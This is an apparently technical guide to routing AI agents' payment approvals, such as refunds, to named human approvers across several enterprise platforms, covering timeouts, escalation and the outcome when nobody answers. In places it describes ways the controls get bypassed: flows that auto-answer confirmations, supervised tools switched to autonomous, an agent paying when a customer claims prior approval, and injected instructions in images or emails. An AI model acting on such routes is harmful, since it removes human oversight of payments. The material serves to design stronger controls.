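In Agent Script, Salesforce's language for defining agents, the same setting is a property called require_user_confirmation. The *Agent Script Reference* defines it as whether "the customer must confirm" before the action runs. This suits an agent that is about to change a customer's delivery address, since she knows where she lives. A refund needs someone else's approval, because the kettle customer would readily approve a payment to herself.

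It is unclear whether the setting has any effect when a flow or an outside program starts the agent. Salesforce explains the setting in its guides to building actions and separately explains how flows and programs call an agent, but neither explanation covers the combination. According to Salesforce, a flow sends the agent a message and stores the agent's response in a variable. If the agent asks for confirmation, its question would probably be stored as that response. The flow would then go on to its next step with "Shall I refund $140?" in the variable, and might finish without an error even though the agent hadn't issued the refund.

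A builder could make the flow answer "yes" in the same session whenever the agent asks. This would probably get the refund paid, but the approval would be worthless because the flow would give the same answer for every claim. Telling the model to treat all refunds as confirmed would be no better.

A program that uses the Agent API can handle a confirmation prompt better. In Salesforce's *Agent API Examples*, the program starts a session, receives the agent's messages and sends replies with the same session ID, so it could show the agent's question to a supervisor and return her answer. Salesforce's *Agent API Considerations* gives each call a limit of 120 seconds, but she could take longer because her answer could go in a later call. The program's developer would have to build that exchange, and the session would have to remain open until she replied.

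For event-driven agents, however, Salesforce discourages actions that ask for clarification, and it recommends an explicit session timeout because no user is there to extend the interaction. A retailer can't easily follow this advice and also require confirmation in the session for every action that changes a record. It has to get approval for the payment tool outside the session or let the tool run without approval.

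### A rule that finished while the agent waited

A silent failure like the one that seems possible in Agentforce has happened with Rovo, Atlassian's family of AI agents. In a post on Atlassian's developer forum, *Rovo Agents stopped working well from Automation*, a customer reported that agents no longer worked when Jira's automation rules started them, though the same agents still worked in the chat window. The rules finished without errors, and the agents' logs were empty.

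The customer found the cause by adding a step that saved each agent's response as a comment. The agents had started, but they either asked for more input or described what they intended to do, then stopped without doing the work. An automation rule cannot continue a chat, so nothing further happened. A few weeks earlier, the same agents had completed their tasks from the first prompt alone.

The post doesn't mention an approval setting, so this may not have been an approval gate. The model may have behaved as if it were in a conversation, where people normally announce a plan and wait for a reply. An agent can therefore stop to ask even after its builder has removed every confirmation prompt. Like the ServiceNow case, this is one customer's account, but all of that customer's custom agents were affected, which makes a change in the product more likely than a mistake in one agent.

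The retailer's automation should copy the customer's method. Before treating a refund as finished, it should check for the payment gateway's transaction ID rather than rely on the agent's text response, and it should alert someone if the ID is missing.

### What an outside review could establish

Independent reviewers have not established how these controls behave when no user is present. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, covers ServiceNow in *AI Agents*. Its reviewers record that an agent built on the platform can ask a user for approval before it continues. They found no third-party testing, internal safety evaluations or description of sandboxing (confining an agent so that its mistakes can't spread). ServiceNow may have done such work without the reviewers finding it.

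The index relies heavily on links to public material, which a reviewer can use to establish that an approval control exists. Checking whether the control works in an unattended run requires an experiment. A tester could mark a payment tool as supervised, start the agent from an event, and record whether any money moves, where the approval request appears and who can answer it, then repeat the run with the override property on. A customer with a test environment could run both tests in an afternoon, and should probably repeat them after each major upgrade.

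### When the builder removes the prompt

Copilot Studio's older confirmation setting and Agentforce's are both off by default, so many builders never have to remove a prompt. Those who turned one on may find that turning it off again is the quickest way to fix a stalled agent. In Copilot Studio, the setting applies to a specific tool within a specific agent. If the analyst turns it off so that the Saturday run can finish, a clerk who uses the same agent in Teams on Tuesday presumably loses the prompt too, even though she is there to answer it.

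Glean's version avoids this loss. An administrator can let background and scheduled agents make changes without confirmation, and Glean still shows the prompt whenever a user is present. However, the switch applies to a whole pack of actions, so a company that wants its agent to update cases overnight but not issue payments has to create a separate pack for the permitted actions. Glean also advises administrators to turn off destructive actions, such as deleting or closing records, before they use the switch.

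With either Glean's design or a deleted prompt, the agent would pay the kettle refund on Saturday night without anyone having read the claim. YashKumarV's change from supervised to autonomous tools would have the same effect. That change got a stalled incident agent working, and it would look just as successful on a refund agent. Stalled cases would clear and customers would get their money, including any who had lied about the damage.

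## Sending the approval request to a named person

The retailer doesn't have to choose between a prompt that nobody sees and a payment that nobody checks. It can send the question to the refunds supervisor wherever she normally works. An *out-of-session approval* is a gate that sends the request to a named person by email, chat or task list and waits for the reply. For the kettle, it would work like this:

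1. The software holds the payment before any money moves.
2. It stores a request that describes the proposed refund and has a status such as "pending".
3. It chooses an approver and notifies her.
4. When she replies, it matches her answer to the run that asked the question.
5. It pays the refund if she approved it, and otherwise skips the payment.

In a chat, most of this needs no setup, because the approver is whoever is typing and the answer follows the question in the same conversation. Outside a chat, the builder has to set up each step, and each can fail separately.

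Copilot Studio's computer-use tool, which operates websites and programs through the screen as a person would, can email a reviewer when it needs a decision. Microsoft normally sends these requests only to the person who made the tool. At the retailer, that would be the analyst, who may have no authority over refunds.

### Approvals in agent flows

Copilot Studio's general-purpose approvals run in an *agent flow*, a fixed sequence of steps that an agent can call or that can run by itself. The builder adds a "Run a multistage approval" action. According to Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)*, this action sends the request to the approvers and pauses the flow until they finish. They can answer in Outlook, in the Approvals app in Teams or on the Power Automate website, so they don't have to open the agent's session.

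Each human stage has a title, one or more approvers and a description of the request. The builder decides whether the first reply settles the stage or everyone has to approve. Conditions between stages can route the request along different paths. In Microsoft's example, an expense claim above $5,000 goes to a manager, then an automated budget check, then finance. By default, a rejection at any stage ends the process.

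If a builder assigns the same person to two stages, the flow fails. Suppose the retailer requires the supervisor and then the finance manager to approve large refunds. If the supervisor is covering for the finance manager in August and the builder enters her name in both stages, no large refund can go through. The restriction is inconvenient, but a second approval from the same person would add little to the first.

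Microsoft scheduled multistage approvals for general availability on October 15, 2025, but in March 2026 its documentation still labelled them a preview and advised against using previews in production. A retailer should check their current status before using multistage approvals to control payments.

### Getting the answer back to the agent

The supervisor may take hours to reply, but an agent flow can fail if it takes more than two minutes to respond to the agent that called it. Microsoft's training lab *Expense Claims Agent with Approvals (Human-in-the-Loop)* avoids this by splitting the agent's work into two runs. The agent calls the flow, and the flow immediately sends back an empty reply, which ends the first run. The flow then waits for the approval. When the decision arrives, the flow uses the "Execute Agent" action to start the agent again, with a message giving the outcome, the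 employee's name and email address, and the amount. The agent then emails the employee.

The empty reply is risky for a refund agent whose next task is to write to the customer. Because the reply doesn't indicate that the refund is pending, the agent might tell the customer that the payment went through. A short status from the flow, such as "waiting for approval, do not confirm payment", would be safer.

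The message that starts the second run also needs a case number, which the lab's message doesn't have. If one customer has two $140 claims open, and the supervisor approves one and rejects the other, the agent can't match each decision to its claim using only a name and an amount.

The agent also shouldn't make the payment in this second run, because the outcome reaches the model as ordinary text and a customer could fake it by writing "Final outcome of the approval: Approved" in an email. The lab avoids this danger because its agent only sends a notification. For the refund, the flow should make the payment itself, and the agent should only tell the customer.

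### Asking for a figure or a date

Sometimes the supervisor wants to change the refund instead of approving or rejecting it. She might decide to give $70 to a customer who can still use the kettle. Microsoft offers a separate action for this, the request for information, which pauses an agent flow and asks for specific values. According to Microsoft's *Request information from human review*, the reviewer gets a form in Outlook with fields for text, numbers, dates, email addresses or yes/no answers. When she submits it, the flow resumes and can use each answer in later steps.

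If the form goes to several people, the flow uses the first reply and ignores the rest. This works well for a missing order number but less well when colleagues disagree, since an objection that arrives five minutes after the first reply has no effect. The form can only go to people in the company's own Microsoft account system, so the retailer couldn't use it to ask the customer for a photograph.

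The flow resumes after any submission, even if the supervisor answers "No" to "Pay this refund?". Her answer is only a value, so the payment still runs unless the builder has added a condition that checks it. Likewise, a corrected amount has no effect unless the builder has set the next step to use it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Auto-Approvals with a Human-in-the-Loop Flow*, advises builders to test this by submitting a changed figure and confirming that the next step uses the reviewer's number instead of the model's.

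### When the agent can choose not to ask

Builders can also give an agent the request for information as one of its tools. Microsoft (2025) announced this option in November and promised that the agent would trigger the request automatically "whenever the workflow calls for it". But if the agent's tools include both "ask the supervisor" and "pay refund", nothing forces the model to ask the supervisor before it pays the refund.

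An instruction to ask for approval first doesn't stop the agent from acting without it, and the agent may do so when a customer writes that the supervisor has already agreed by phone. Agentforce has the same weakness. In one training exercise, Salesforce has the builder add an instruction to call a particular action for certain questions, and describes this as a guardrail that still lets the AI interpret what the user wants. That is fine for the exercise's questions about holiday activities, but it isn't strict enough for payments.

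The remedy is to take the payment tool away from the agent and put the payment in the same fixed flow as the approval. The agent gets one tool, "request a refund", which starts a flow with these steps:

1. Look up the order in the order system.
2. Send the approval request and wait.
3. Call the payment gateway only if the outcome is "Approved".
4. Record the result on the case and start the agent again to write to the customer.

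The model can still fail to call the flow, but then the customer doesn't get a refund yet. The model can't issue a refund without approval, provided that none of its other tools can reach the payment gateway.

In step 3, a condition that pays "unless the outcome is Rejected" would also pay when the outcome is blank or unexpected. According to Microsoft's *Human in the loop*, a multistage approval can also end in cancellation. The flow should therefore pay on one exact value and stop on any other.

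A builder can go further and have the workflow call the agent. itelio republished a Microsoft notice that scheduled general availability for September 1, 2026, of an "agent node" that lets a workflow run a published agent as one of its steps. The refund email would start the workflow, the agent would read it and return an order number and a summary, and the workflow would do everything else. The agent would no longer decide whether to request a refund, but it could still return the wrong order number, so the approver has to be able to check that number.

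### A model as the approver

An AI model can also decide a stage of a multistage approval. The builder writes criteria, such as "reject if there is no receipt", and supplies text, images or documents. The model then approves or rejects the request and gives a reason. Microsoft promoted these AI approvals as a way to keep requests moving outside business hours.

An AI stage checks whether the supplied material appears to satisfy the written criteria. For the kettle, it could compare the order date with the return window and look for damage in the photograph. The stage can be a useful second check, especially if its instructions are narrower than the agent's. But the model has only the information the flow gives it. Microsoft's *FAQ for AI Approvals* says the model can't ask clarifying questions and may miss things a person would notice, such as an expense that looks too high for the trip.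 The model also has no record of last month's cracked kettle unless the flow looks up earlier claims.

The two models can also make the same mistake because they work from the same evidence. If a customer sends a convincing picture of somebody else's broken kettle, it could fool both the agent and the AI stage. Microsoft warns that images and documents can contain hidden instructions that override the builder's prompt, so one altered receipt might mislead both. A supervisor can be fooled too, but she can phone the customer, and she has to answer for the decision. A company whose rules require two people to agree to a payment therefore shouldn't count an AI stage's "Approved" as the second person's consent.

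Microsoft lists expense claims and invoices among the feature's intended uses, but says it did not design the feature for decisions that affect people's finances, such as insurance claims. A refund for damage seems closer to an insurance claim, since the retailer has to decide whether to believe the customer. For financial transactions, Microsoft recommends making sure the request reaches a human stage.

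The default settings don't guarantee that a person will see the request. When an AI stage rejects a request, the process ends, so an honest customer could lose a claim that no employee has read. When the model can't decide, the request moves on to the next stage. Microsoft gives the example of a $400 expense under instructions to approve anything below $500 and reject anything above $300. Moving on is sensible if the next stage is a person, but in the expenses lab it is a condition that sends claims above €300 to a manager and approves the rest. If an undecided claim follows the same path as an approved one, a €200 claim with an unreadable receipt would be approved without the model or a person having judged it valid. A builder can check this by submitting a blurred receipt for a small amount.

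### ServiceNow's support user

Three inputs to the ServiceNow flow action that runs an agent determine how approval works. *Execution mode* sets whether the agent needs a person's input or approval. *Support User* names the person the assistant contacts in supervised mode. *Wait for completion* pauses the flow until the agent finishes and returns its results.

ServiceNow requires the support user to meet the agent's security criteria. If the agent runs as a dynamic user, the builder has to pick someone with the roles needed to run it. For refunds, the support user needs both a suitable ServiceNow role and authority over refunds, which rules out a finance director without the role and a system administrator without the authority.

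If the builder leaves "Wait for completion" off, the flow can continue while the agent is still waiting for an answer. ServiceNow's example flow sends an email after the agent finishes. Without the pause, a similar refund flow might email the customer that her money is on its way before the support user has seen the request.

In the action's results, the agent's status is "success" when the agent runs and "failure" when it doesn't, so a run in which the support user refused the refund might still count as a success. The flow should check for a transaction ID here too, which the builder can define as an expected output.

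It's also unclear what the support user approves. ServiceNow says supervised mode requires input or approval "to run the AI agent", but also says the support user reviews and authorizes the agent's work. Approving a run before the agent has looked up the order is very different from approving a $140 payment. The retailer should run a test refund and check whether the approval request shows the amount.

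In ServiceNow's agentic workflows, other users can view a workflow's questions, but only the person named in a specific field can answer them. *In-product experience for agentic workflows* called this field "Supervised by" in November 2025, and by October 2026 ServiceNow had renamed it "Owner" without changing the rule. The rule prevents a passing colleague from approving a refund, and it also prevents a second supervisor from acting on a request they can read. A shared "refunds desk" account might get around this, but then the record wouldn't show who had approved the payment.

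ServiceNow notifies people mainly inside its own product. The design guidelines in ServiceNow's *Starting agentic workflows* state that when a workflow starts by itself, only staff assigned to the record should get a notification. They see a badge on the assistant's icon and a banner when they open the record. If nobody has been assigned the refund case yet, it's unclear who would get either. The list of workflows on a record may not help, because it shows the results of an event-triggered workflow only once that workflow is complete.

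A builder could instead use ServiceNow's ordinary approvals, which staff already answer for other requests. ServiceNow's *Platform Approval assistance AI agent* describes an agent that finds a user's assigned requests in the Approvals table and can prepare a checklist from company policy. Approvers can use it in Teams or ServiceNow. If the flow creates an ordinary approval and then makes the payment itself, the retailer gets the same protection as with a Copilot Studio agent flow.

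### Holding an Agentforce action

Salesforce had approval processes long before it had AI agents, and a flow can start one, as in Salesforce's *Automate How Agents Accept and Decline Shift Assignments* (where the "agents" are human staff). In these processes, an administrator chooses who approves each step and whether that person's delegate may answer instead, according to Workato's *Salesforce approval process*.

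Since spring 2025, builders have also been able to create the whole process in Salesforce's flow tool, as an *approval orchestration*. Doroftei's *Salesforce Flow Approval Processes* describes its two main parts: an approval step, which gives a person a form to fill in, and a background step, which runs a flow with no one present. The approver can be a user, a group or a queue (a shared list of work). Approvers can reply to the notification email with a keyword or open the record, and staff can reassign a waiting request.

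Doroftei's example is a sales deal, but the same parts can hold an agent's refund for approval. The agent's only refund action would create a "refund request" record. The new record would start the orchestration, which would send an approval request to the refunds queue, and a background step would then make the payment. The approver fills in the form and the agent never sees it, so the lack of form support in autonomous runs isn't an obstacle. The builder chooses which user the background step runs as, so the agent's account needs no permission to make payments.

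In Doroftei's example, the background step comes after the manager's decision and writes the outcome to the record, whether it was "Approve" or "Reject". A builder who replaced that step with a payment would also pay the rejected refunds, so the payment needs its own condition that the decision was "Approve".

An orchestration can also start directly from another process instead of from a new record. A reader of Doroftei's article who tried this got an error because the request had no submitter. Another reader fixed the error by passing the ID of the logged-in user who had clicked a button. An unattended run has no such user, so the builder would probably have to supply the agent user's ID.

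### What a $12,000 request should show

Bertram's tutorial includes a harder case than the kettle refund, a $12,000 refund to a customer whose account is 90 days overdue. Suppose the customer is a hotel that bought 20 coffee machines at $600 each and says they all arrived damaged. Bertram recommends showing the approver the amount, the justification, the model's interpretation and a link to the original request, so she can decide from one screen.

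In the tutorial, the model extracts the type of request, the amount, the justification and the urgency from the email. Those details are a good start, but they leave out the overdue account, which is why this refund requires judgment. The hotel is unlikely to mention its unpaid bills, so the flow has to look them up. It should also look up what the hotel paid for the order, any refunds already made on it and the account that will receive the money. If the hotel owes the retailer $8,000, the supervisor may prefer to set the refund against the debt.

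The request should keep these facts separate from anything the customer or the model wrote. A summary that reads "20 damaged machines, replacement refused, refund agreed with sales" mixes two claims about the past with a supposed approval, and all of it may come from the hotel's email. The supervisor needs to see which figures came from the order system and which statements she still has to check.

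Multistage approvals in Copilot Studio don't support file attachments, so photographs can't be attached to the request. The builder can link to the case instead, as long as the approver has permission to open it. Every approval request also shows the name of the person who created the flow, which Microsoft does to prevent senders from disguising themselves. The supervisor should know that the analyst's name appears because the analyst created the flow, and doesn't mean the analyst has looked at the claim.

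### When the order changes before the reply

The agent sends the hotel's request on Saturday night. On Monday at nine, the hotel phones, and a clerk refunds $3,000 for five of the machines. At eleven, the supervisor opens Saturday's request and approves $12,000. If the flow pays what she approved, the hotel gets back $15,000 on a $12,000 order. The supervisor made a reasonable decision based on the information she had, which was two days old.

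In Copilot Studio, the flow copies its values into the approval as inputs, so the request can still show Saturday's figures after the order has changed. A link to the live order helps only if the supervisor opens it. Even then, she might see a remaining balance of $9,000 and approve the request, assuming the flow will pay that amount.

Salesforce can lock the record during an approval to prevent some changes, but the lock doesn't cover a refund that a clerk makes directly in the payment gateway. Salesforce also lets builders add a recall path, a set of background steps that run when someone withdraws the request. The clerk could recall the request before refunding the five machines, but only if she knew about it. Copilot Studio's multistage approvals and ServiceNow's agentic workflows also allow cancellation, with the same limitation.

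A more dependable fix is to have the flow reread the order after the approval, immediately before the payment. It should compare the remaining balance, the order's status and the receiving account with the values in the request. If any has changed, the flow should send a new request rather than just reduce the payment to $9,000, because the supervisor agreed to a claim for 20 machines and might think differently about the remaining 15.

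The evidence can change as well as the order. If the hotel writes on Sunday that only four machines are damaged, its email may start a new run while the old request stays open with the original claim. The flow can catch this by checking whether the case has changed since it sent the request, as long as new emails update the same case.

The extra check makes some approvals take longer. For a $140 kettle, the retailer might accept a small risk and compare only the balance, while for $12,000, a second request takes the supervisor a few minutes.

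### How the approval routes compare

| Route | Who gets the request | Where they answer | Who else may answer | Can the agent skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio: multistage approval | The people named in each human stage | Outlook, Teams or the Power Automate website | Anyone else named in the stage, if the first reply settles it | Yes, if it has its own payment tool; no, if only the flow can pay after approval |
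| Copilot Studio: request for information | The people named in the request, all inside the company | A form in Outlook | Anyone else named, but only the first reply counts | Yes, if the request is just one of its tools; in a fixed flow no, but the flow must check the answer |
| ServiceNow: supervised flow action | One support user | The assistant's panel in ServiceNow | Nobody, though others can view the questions | Not by the model's choice, but a builder or administrator can switch to autonomous mode |
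| Agentforce: approval orchestration | A user, group or queue | An email reply, the record or the Approvals app | Members of the group or queue, or a person who receives the request by reassignment | Yes, if it has its own payment action; no, if only a background step can pay after approval |

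## What happens when nobody answers

A request can reach the refunds supervisor's inbox and still get no reply, because she is asleep, on leave or no longer with the company. The *default on silence* is what the system does with a pending action when the approver has not replied by the deadline. For the $140 kettle refund, there are five possibilities:

- **Keep waiting.** The request stays open until somebody answers it.
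- **Expire.** The run ends without a decision, and the case looks unfinished.
- **Refuse.** The system records a "no" and carries on, perhaps by emailing the customer.
- **Proceed.** The system pays the refund as if the supervisor had approved it.
- **Ask someone else.** The request goes to a second person, with a new deadline.

Every system has one of these defaults, even if nobody chose it. If the builder sets no deadline, the agent waits until someone answers or some other limit in the software ends the run.

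HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* is unusually explicit about what happens when a request goes unanswered. HiveMQ's agents work with data from industrial equipment and can, for example, change the threshold at which a sensor reading counts as a problem. The builder can choose "continue", "skip" or "reject" for unanswered requests. Both "skip" and "reject" leave the action undone, but according to HiveMQ's *Respond to a Feedback Request*, only "reject" records a refusal. By default, the agent waits five minutes and then goes ahead.

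HiveMQ describes a "controlled" action as one that runs only after a person explicitly approves it. But the timeout setting for these actions also accepts "continue", which is the agent's default when there is no other setting. Read literally, this means that if a builder marks an action as controlled but forgets to set the timeout, the action could run unapproved after five minutes. HiveMQ recommends "reject" for these actions, and its customers should probably set it explicitly.

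### Microsoft's 30-day limit

When nobody answers an approval request in Copilot Studio, the default outcome comes from a limit on how long a flow can run. Jones explains that a single run can last at most 30 days, including time spent waiting for approval (*Power Automate's 30-Day Run Limit*, 2026). Bertram applies the same limit to pauses in Copilot Studio. The 30 days begin when the run starts and don't restart at a later stage. If the supervisor takes 22 days to approve the hotel's $12,000 refund, the finance manager has at most eight days left to give the second approval.

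Microsoft's figures differ slightly. According to its list of known issues, an approval flow fails after 28 days, while a support note puts the approval timeout at 29.5 days and the failure of the run at 30. Refunds shouldn't wait four weeks, so the difference hardly matters for them.

It matters more whether the request stays in the approver's list after it times out. According to Microsoft's limits as quoted by SharePains (2018), a timed-out approval used to disappear from the list, and anyone who tried to answer it got an error message. Microsoft now says that the flow fails but the approval stays in the list until the requester or an administrator deletes it manually. The old behaviour was arguably better, because the supervisor could see from the error that her answer was too late. Now she can approve a request that still looks open and believe that the hotel will be paid, even though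 no flow is waiting for her answer.

The payment doesn't happen, so this default has the same financial effect as a refusal. But the flow's later steps normally run only if the approval step succeeded, so the customer doesn't get the email either. Staff who investigate may also find little information, since Microsoft keeps the run history for only about as long as a run can last.

### Setting a shorter deadline

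Bertram advises builders to set their own deadline well before the platform's. In the settings of a standard approval action, the builder enters a duration such as "PT6H" for six hours or "P3D" for three days. The builder then adds a branch after the approval, opens "Configure run after", selects "has timed out" and clears "is successful". The steps in that branch run only if the deadline passes without a decision. Microsoft's *Employ robust error handling* also recommends "Configure run after" for handling steps that fail.

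The payment step needs the opposite setting. If a builder selects both boxes for it, the step can run after a timeout as well as after a reply. A check that the outcome is exactly "Approve" would still stop the payment after a timeout, because a request that timed out doesn't have that outcome. Microsoft tests for the same value in its example of a standard approval.

Three days also means 72 hours, weekends included. A request that goes out at 6 pm on Friday expires at 6 pm on Monday, which gives the supervisor one working day. If the retailer wants three working days, the flow has to calculate the deadline itself.

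Jones suggests sending a reminder about an ordinary purchase approval after two business days, escalating it after four and letting it expire after seven. On expiry, the flow marks the purchase "Expired", and the person responsible for the process can restart it. Without that label, staff can't tell whether somebody refused the request, lost it or is still thinking about it. Jones also recommends testing the timeout with a short value, because few builders will wait a month to find out whether the timeout branch contains any steps.

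These instructions are for Power Automate's standard approvals. Microsoft said in July 2025 that it expected to add reminders and delegation to multistage approvals over time, so a builder should check whether the current version includes either feature before relying on it.

### Keeping a decision alive after the run ends

Some approvals can legitimately take more than a month. The retailer might want the manufacturer to inspect the hotel's 20 coffee machines before anyone decides on the refund. For such cases, Microsoft recommends splitting the work between two flows, and its step-by-step instructions work like this:

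1. The first flow sends the request with an action called "Create an approval", and then ends.
2. The approval remains as a record in Dataverse (called the Common Data Service when Microsoft wrote the instructions).
3. When the approver answers, the record's result field changes, and that change starts the second flow.
4. The second flow reads the result and acts on it.

The two-flow pattern works because "Create an approval" doesn't make the run wait for an answer. The usual action, "Start and wait for an approval", blocks the run until the approver answers or the action times out, as Microsoft's *Differences between flow approval actions* explains. With two flows, no run is open while the approval is pending, so there is no run for the 30-day limit to end.

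Bertram describes a variant in which the second flow picks up the approval's ID and waits for the answer. This is weaker because the second flow also has a 30-day limit. SharePoint Europe's *How to Overcome the Power Automate Approvals 30 days Limit* gets around the limit by restarting the wait each time it times out. Microsoft also warns that a flow can get stuck if the approver answers before the flow reaches its waiting step. Microsoft's version avoids both problems because the answer starts the second flow.

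The second flow in Microsoft's example starts whenever the result of any approval changes, which would include holiday requests and purchase orders in the same environment. The flow therefore has to check whether the approval is for a refund, and if so which one. Jones suggests keeping a separate business record with the request's ID, the approval's ID, the deadline and the outcome.

The retailer also loses its only deadline, because a request that no longer depends on a run can stay open for a year. Jones's solution is a scheduled flow that finds overdue records, sends a reminder and sets the next date for action. That flow can also fail, so it needs an owner and an alert. Checking the order just before payment becomes more important, since the approver may be responding to a request that is months old.

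Microsoft's archived release note *Long-lived approvals and flows on Common Data Service* described another option, letting flows run for up to a year if they use only Microsoft's database connector and built-in actions. A refund flow has to call a payment gateway, so it probably wouldn't qualify.

### The two-minute limit

Builders can easily confuse the 30-day limit with the limit on how long a flow can take to respond to the agent that called it. Microsoft's *Speed up agent flow execution with express mode (preview)* gives a default of two minutes for this response, so an approval that takes an hour exceeds that limit even though it is well within the 30 days.

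Microsoft has relaxed the shorter limit. Microsoft's *Asynchronous response support for agent flows* states that from May 2026, a flow can run past two minutes and send its response to the agent when it finishes, but only in environments on Microsoft's newer infrastructure. The conversation must also be on a channel that can receive a late response. Late responses work fully in Teams, but not in Microsoft 365 Copilot or on telephone channels. Other channels may support them, but Microsoft hasn't formally tested those. Collab365's *Microsoft limits async agent flow callbacks by channel* dates this channel guidance to June 16, 2026.

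Splitting the agent's work into two runs, as in Microsoft's expenses lab, still seems safer for the kettle refund, because the refund starts from a mailbox and Microsoft's guidance covers only chat and telephone channels.

In environments without the new feature, the agent may receive a "flow completed" response while the flow is still running in the background. This response is even more likely than the lab's empty reply to make the agent tell the customer that her refund has gone through. A builder who turns on the new setting, asynchronous response, may also find that the flow has disappeared from the tool list. According to a Microsoft troubleshooting guide, flows with this setting turned on don't appear among the tools that an agent can call synchronously.

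### Runs that stay "Ongoing" in ServiceNow

A supervised run in ServiceNow can stay open when nobody answers it. In the ServiceNow forum thread *Agentic Workflow gets stuck after trigger*, adityavsing reported that a workflow had passed many tests and then, within a few hours, every new run got stuck in progress. A reply pointed to a ServiceNow support article about agent runs that stay "Ongoing" because of their supervised mode configuration. adityavsing doubted that this was the cause, since the same workflow had worked until then, and a sudden change in every run does suggest a different fault. Still, the article shows that ServiceNow has seen supervised mode leave runs open, which makes it more likely that an unanswered approval caused YashKumarV's trigger problem.

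In YashKumarV's log, an open conversation blocked a new run on the same record. This error does more damage the longer the approver is away. If the supervisor is gone for a week, the agent may ignore everything the customer adds to her case that week, including a message withdrawing the claim. YashKumarV asked how to close or reset the conversation, but the replies mostly discussed supervised mode. Staff can cancel a workflow by hand from its card on the record, if they know the card is there.

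A conversation may stay open even after its workflow finishes. ServiceNow's *Ending agentic workflows* advises designers not to end the conversation, so that the user can keep talking to the assistant. The conversation then closes only after a period of inactivity. It isn't clear whether the check that blocked YashKumarV counts these conversations. If it does, a photograph that arrives an hour after the supervisor's decision could also fail to start a run.

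ServiceNow's *AI Agents FAQ & Troubleshooting* (2025) documents a two-hour timeout for the assistant's panel. To change it, an administrator should check the panel's own idle timeout and a system property, but the property applies to all of Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's chatbot. Raising the property to three days for refund approvals could keep ordinary chats open that long too.

It is uncertain whether the two-hour timeout applies to pending approvals. *How Do You Abort/Stop a Running AI Agent* (SN Arch Guy, 2025) reports that one run was cancelled "after some timeout period" but doesn't give its length. If the two-hour limit applies, a request that arrives at 6 pm on Friday expires by 8 pm. If it doesn't, the request may wait until somebody cancels it. A builder can test this in an afternoon by starting a supervised test run, leaving the approval request unanswered for three hours, then trying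 to answer it and to start another run on the same record.

ServiceNow describes an on-screen alert for when a workflow has a question, but no reminder for someone who isn't looking at the screen. Only the named owner can answer, so her absence can hold up the refund. A retailer that needs deadlines is probably better off with ServiceNow's ordinary approvals and a scheduled check for overdue ones.

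### Unanswered approvals in Agentforce

Salesforce doesn't seem to publish a default deadline for the approval step that can hold an Agentforce refund, so a builder should assume that the step waits until somebody acts. If the approval process also locks the record, the record presumably stays locked until then, and a clerk who wants to correct the case has to find someone who can unlock it or recall the request.

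One person's absence matters less if the request goes to a queue. The builder can also add a scheduled flow that checks each morning for refund requests more than a day old and alerts a manager, who reassigns them.

None of this helps if the agent asks for confirmation in its own session, because the flow that called the agent probably continues and leaves no pending request to reassign.

### Asking somebody else

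A missing answer doesn't always mean that the approver ignored the request. Microsoft's known issues include several ways for a request to go astray:

- The notification's status is "Sent", but a filter has put the email in the spam folder.
- The approver is an outside accountant who never accepted the invitation to the company's account system. Microsoft drops such guests from the list of approvers, and if nobody is left, the approval fails with an error.
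- The supervisor answered by email, but the card in Teams doesn't update and still looks unanswered.

A multistage approval can also stall when no person is at fault, and then a reminder to the supervisor won't help. Microsoft warns that an approval with an AI stage doesn't proceed if the environment doesn't have enough Copilot Credits, Microsoft's usage currency.

The simplest way to cover for an absent approver is to name more than one at the start. Microsoft promotes this for requests for information. It is quick, though each approver may assume that the other will deal with the refund. Bertram instead suggests sending a new, high-priority request to a manager or backup approver once the deadline has passed. This adds a day or two but makes only one person responsible at a time. The backup must be available and have the authority to approve a $12,000 refund.

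The original request can cause a wrong payment if it stays open after a backup approver has answered. Suppose the finance manager approves the hotel's refund as a backup, and the supervisor then returns and approves the request still in her list. In a single flow, her answer probably has no effect, because the flow has moved on. With the two-flow pattern, each approval can start the payment flow, so the hotel could receive $24,000. It would be just as bad if the supervisor's late approval paid a refund that the finance manager had refused.

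Jones advises checking whether the record is already completed or cancelled before acting on any response. The retailer could also store the ID of the current approval request on the case and pay only if the response matches that ID. Escalation should then replace the ID and, where possible, cancel the old request.

Asking someone else only postpones the choice of a default. If the finance manager doesn't answer either, the flow still has to hold the refund, refuse it or pay it.

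### When it is better to go ahead

A simple rule helps with that choice. Let *q* be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, *H* the harm of a wrong action, and *D* the cost of not acting when the action was right. If the system proceeds on silence, its expected loss is *qH*. If it refuses, its expected loss is (1 − *q*)*D*, because refusing does damage only when the customer deserved the money. Proceeding is better only when:

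*qH* < (1 − *q*)*D*

This is the same as saying that *q* must be below *D* / (*H* + *D*).

Suppose a wrong refund to the hotel costs the retailer $12,000, and refusing a valid one costs $50 in staff time and goodwill. The break-even *q* is 50 / 12,050, or about 0.4%, so the agent would have to be right on more than 99.5% of such claims for paying without an answer to make sense. If it is right 99% of the time, paying has an expected cost of $120, compared with $49.50 for refusing.

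The result is different for the kettle. If a wrong refund costs $140 and refusing a valid one costs $20, paying and refusing lose about the same when one in eight cracked-kettle claims (12.5%) is invalid. A retailer that expects fewer invalid claims than that should pay.

The hard part is estimating *q*. The agent's overall error rate understates it, because the flow sends the supervisor only the doubtful cases. An agent that is wrong about 1% of all refunds might be wrong about 10% of those that need approval. The default can also change *q*. Once dishonest customers learn that the retailer pays claims left unanswered over a weekend, more of them will file on Friday evening.

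The rule also assumes that the chance of getting no answer is fixed, but the retailer can often reduce it. For agents that run outside staffed hours, HiveMQ suggests notifying somebody on call or letting the agent start only when staff are at work. Its third suggestion, continuing after a short timeout, doesn't suit a $12,000 payment because it is meant only for actions that can acceptably run without approval.

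### When waiting gets more expensive

So far, *D* has been a fixed amount, but the cost of not acting usually grows over time. If the hotel can't replace its coffee machines without the money, each day of delay might cost the retailer another $50 in compensation and lost business. With a 5% chance that the claim is false, paying becomes the better choice once *D* passes about $632, on the thirteenth day.

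This is a better argument for escalating on day two than for paying automatically on day 13, because ten minutes of a finance manager's time costs far less than either mistake. A refusal is also easier to reverse than a payment. The retailer can still pay the hotel tomorrow, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudster. So for most refunds, holding the money remains the safe default even as *D* grows, provided the request keeps going to people who can answer it.

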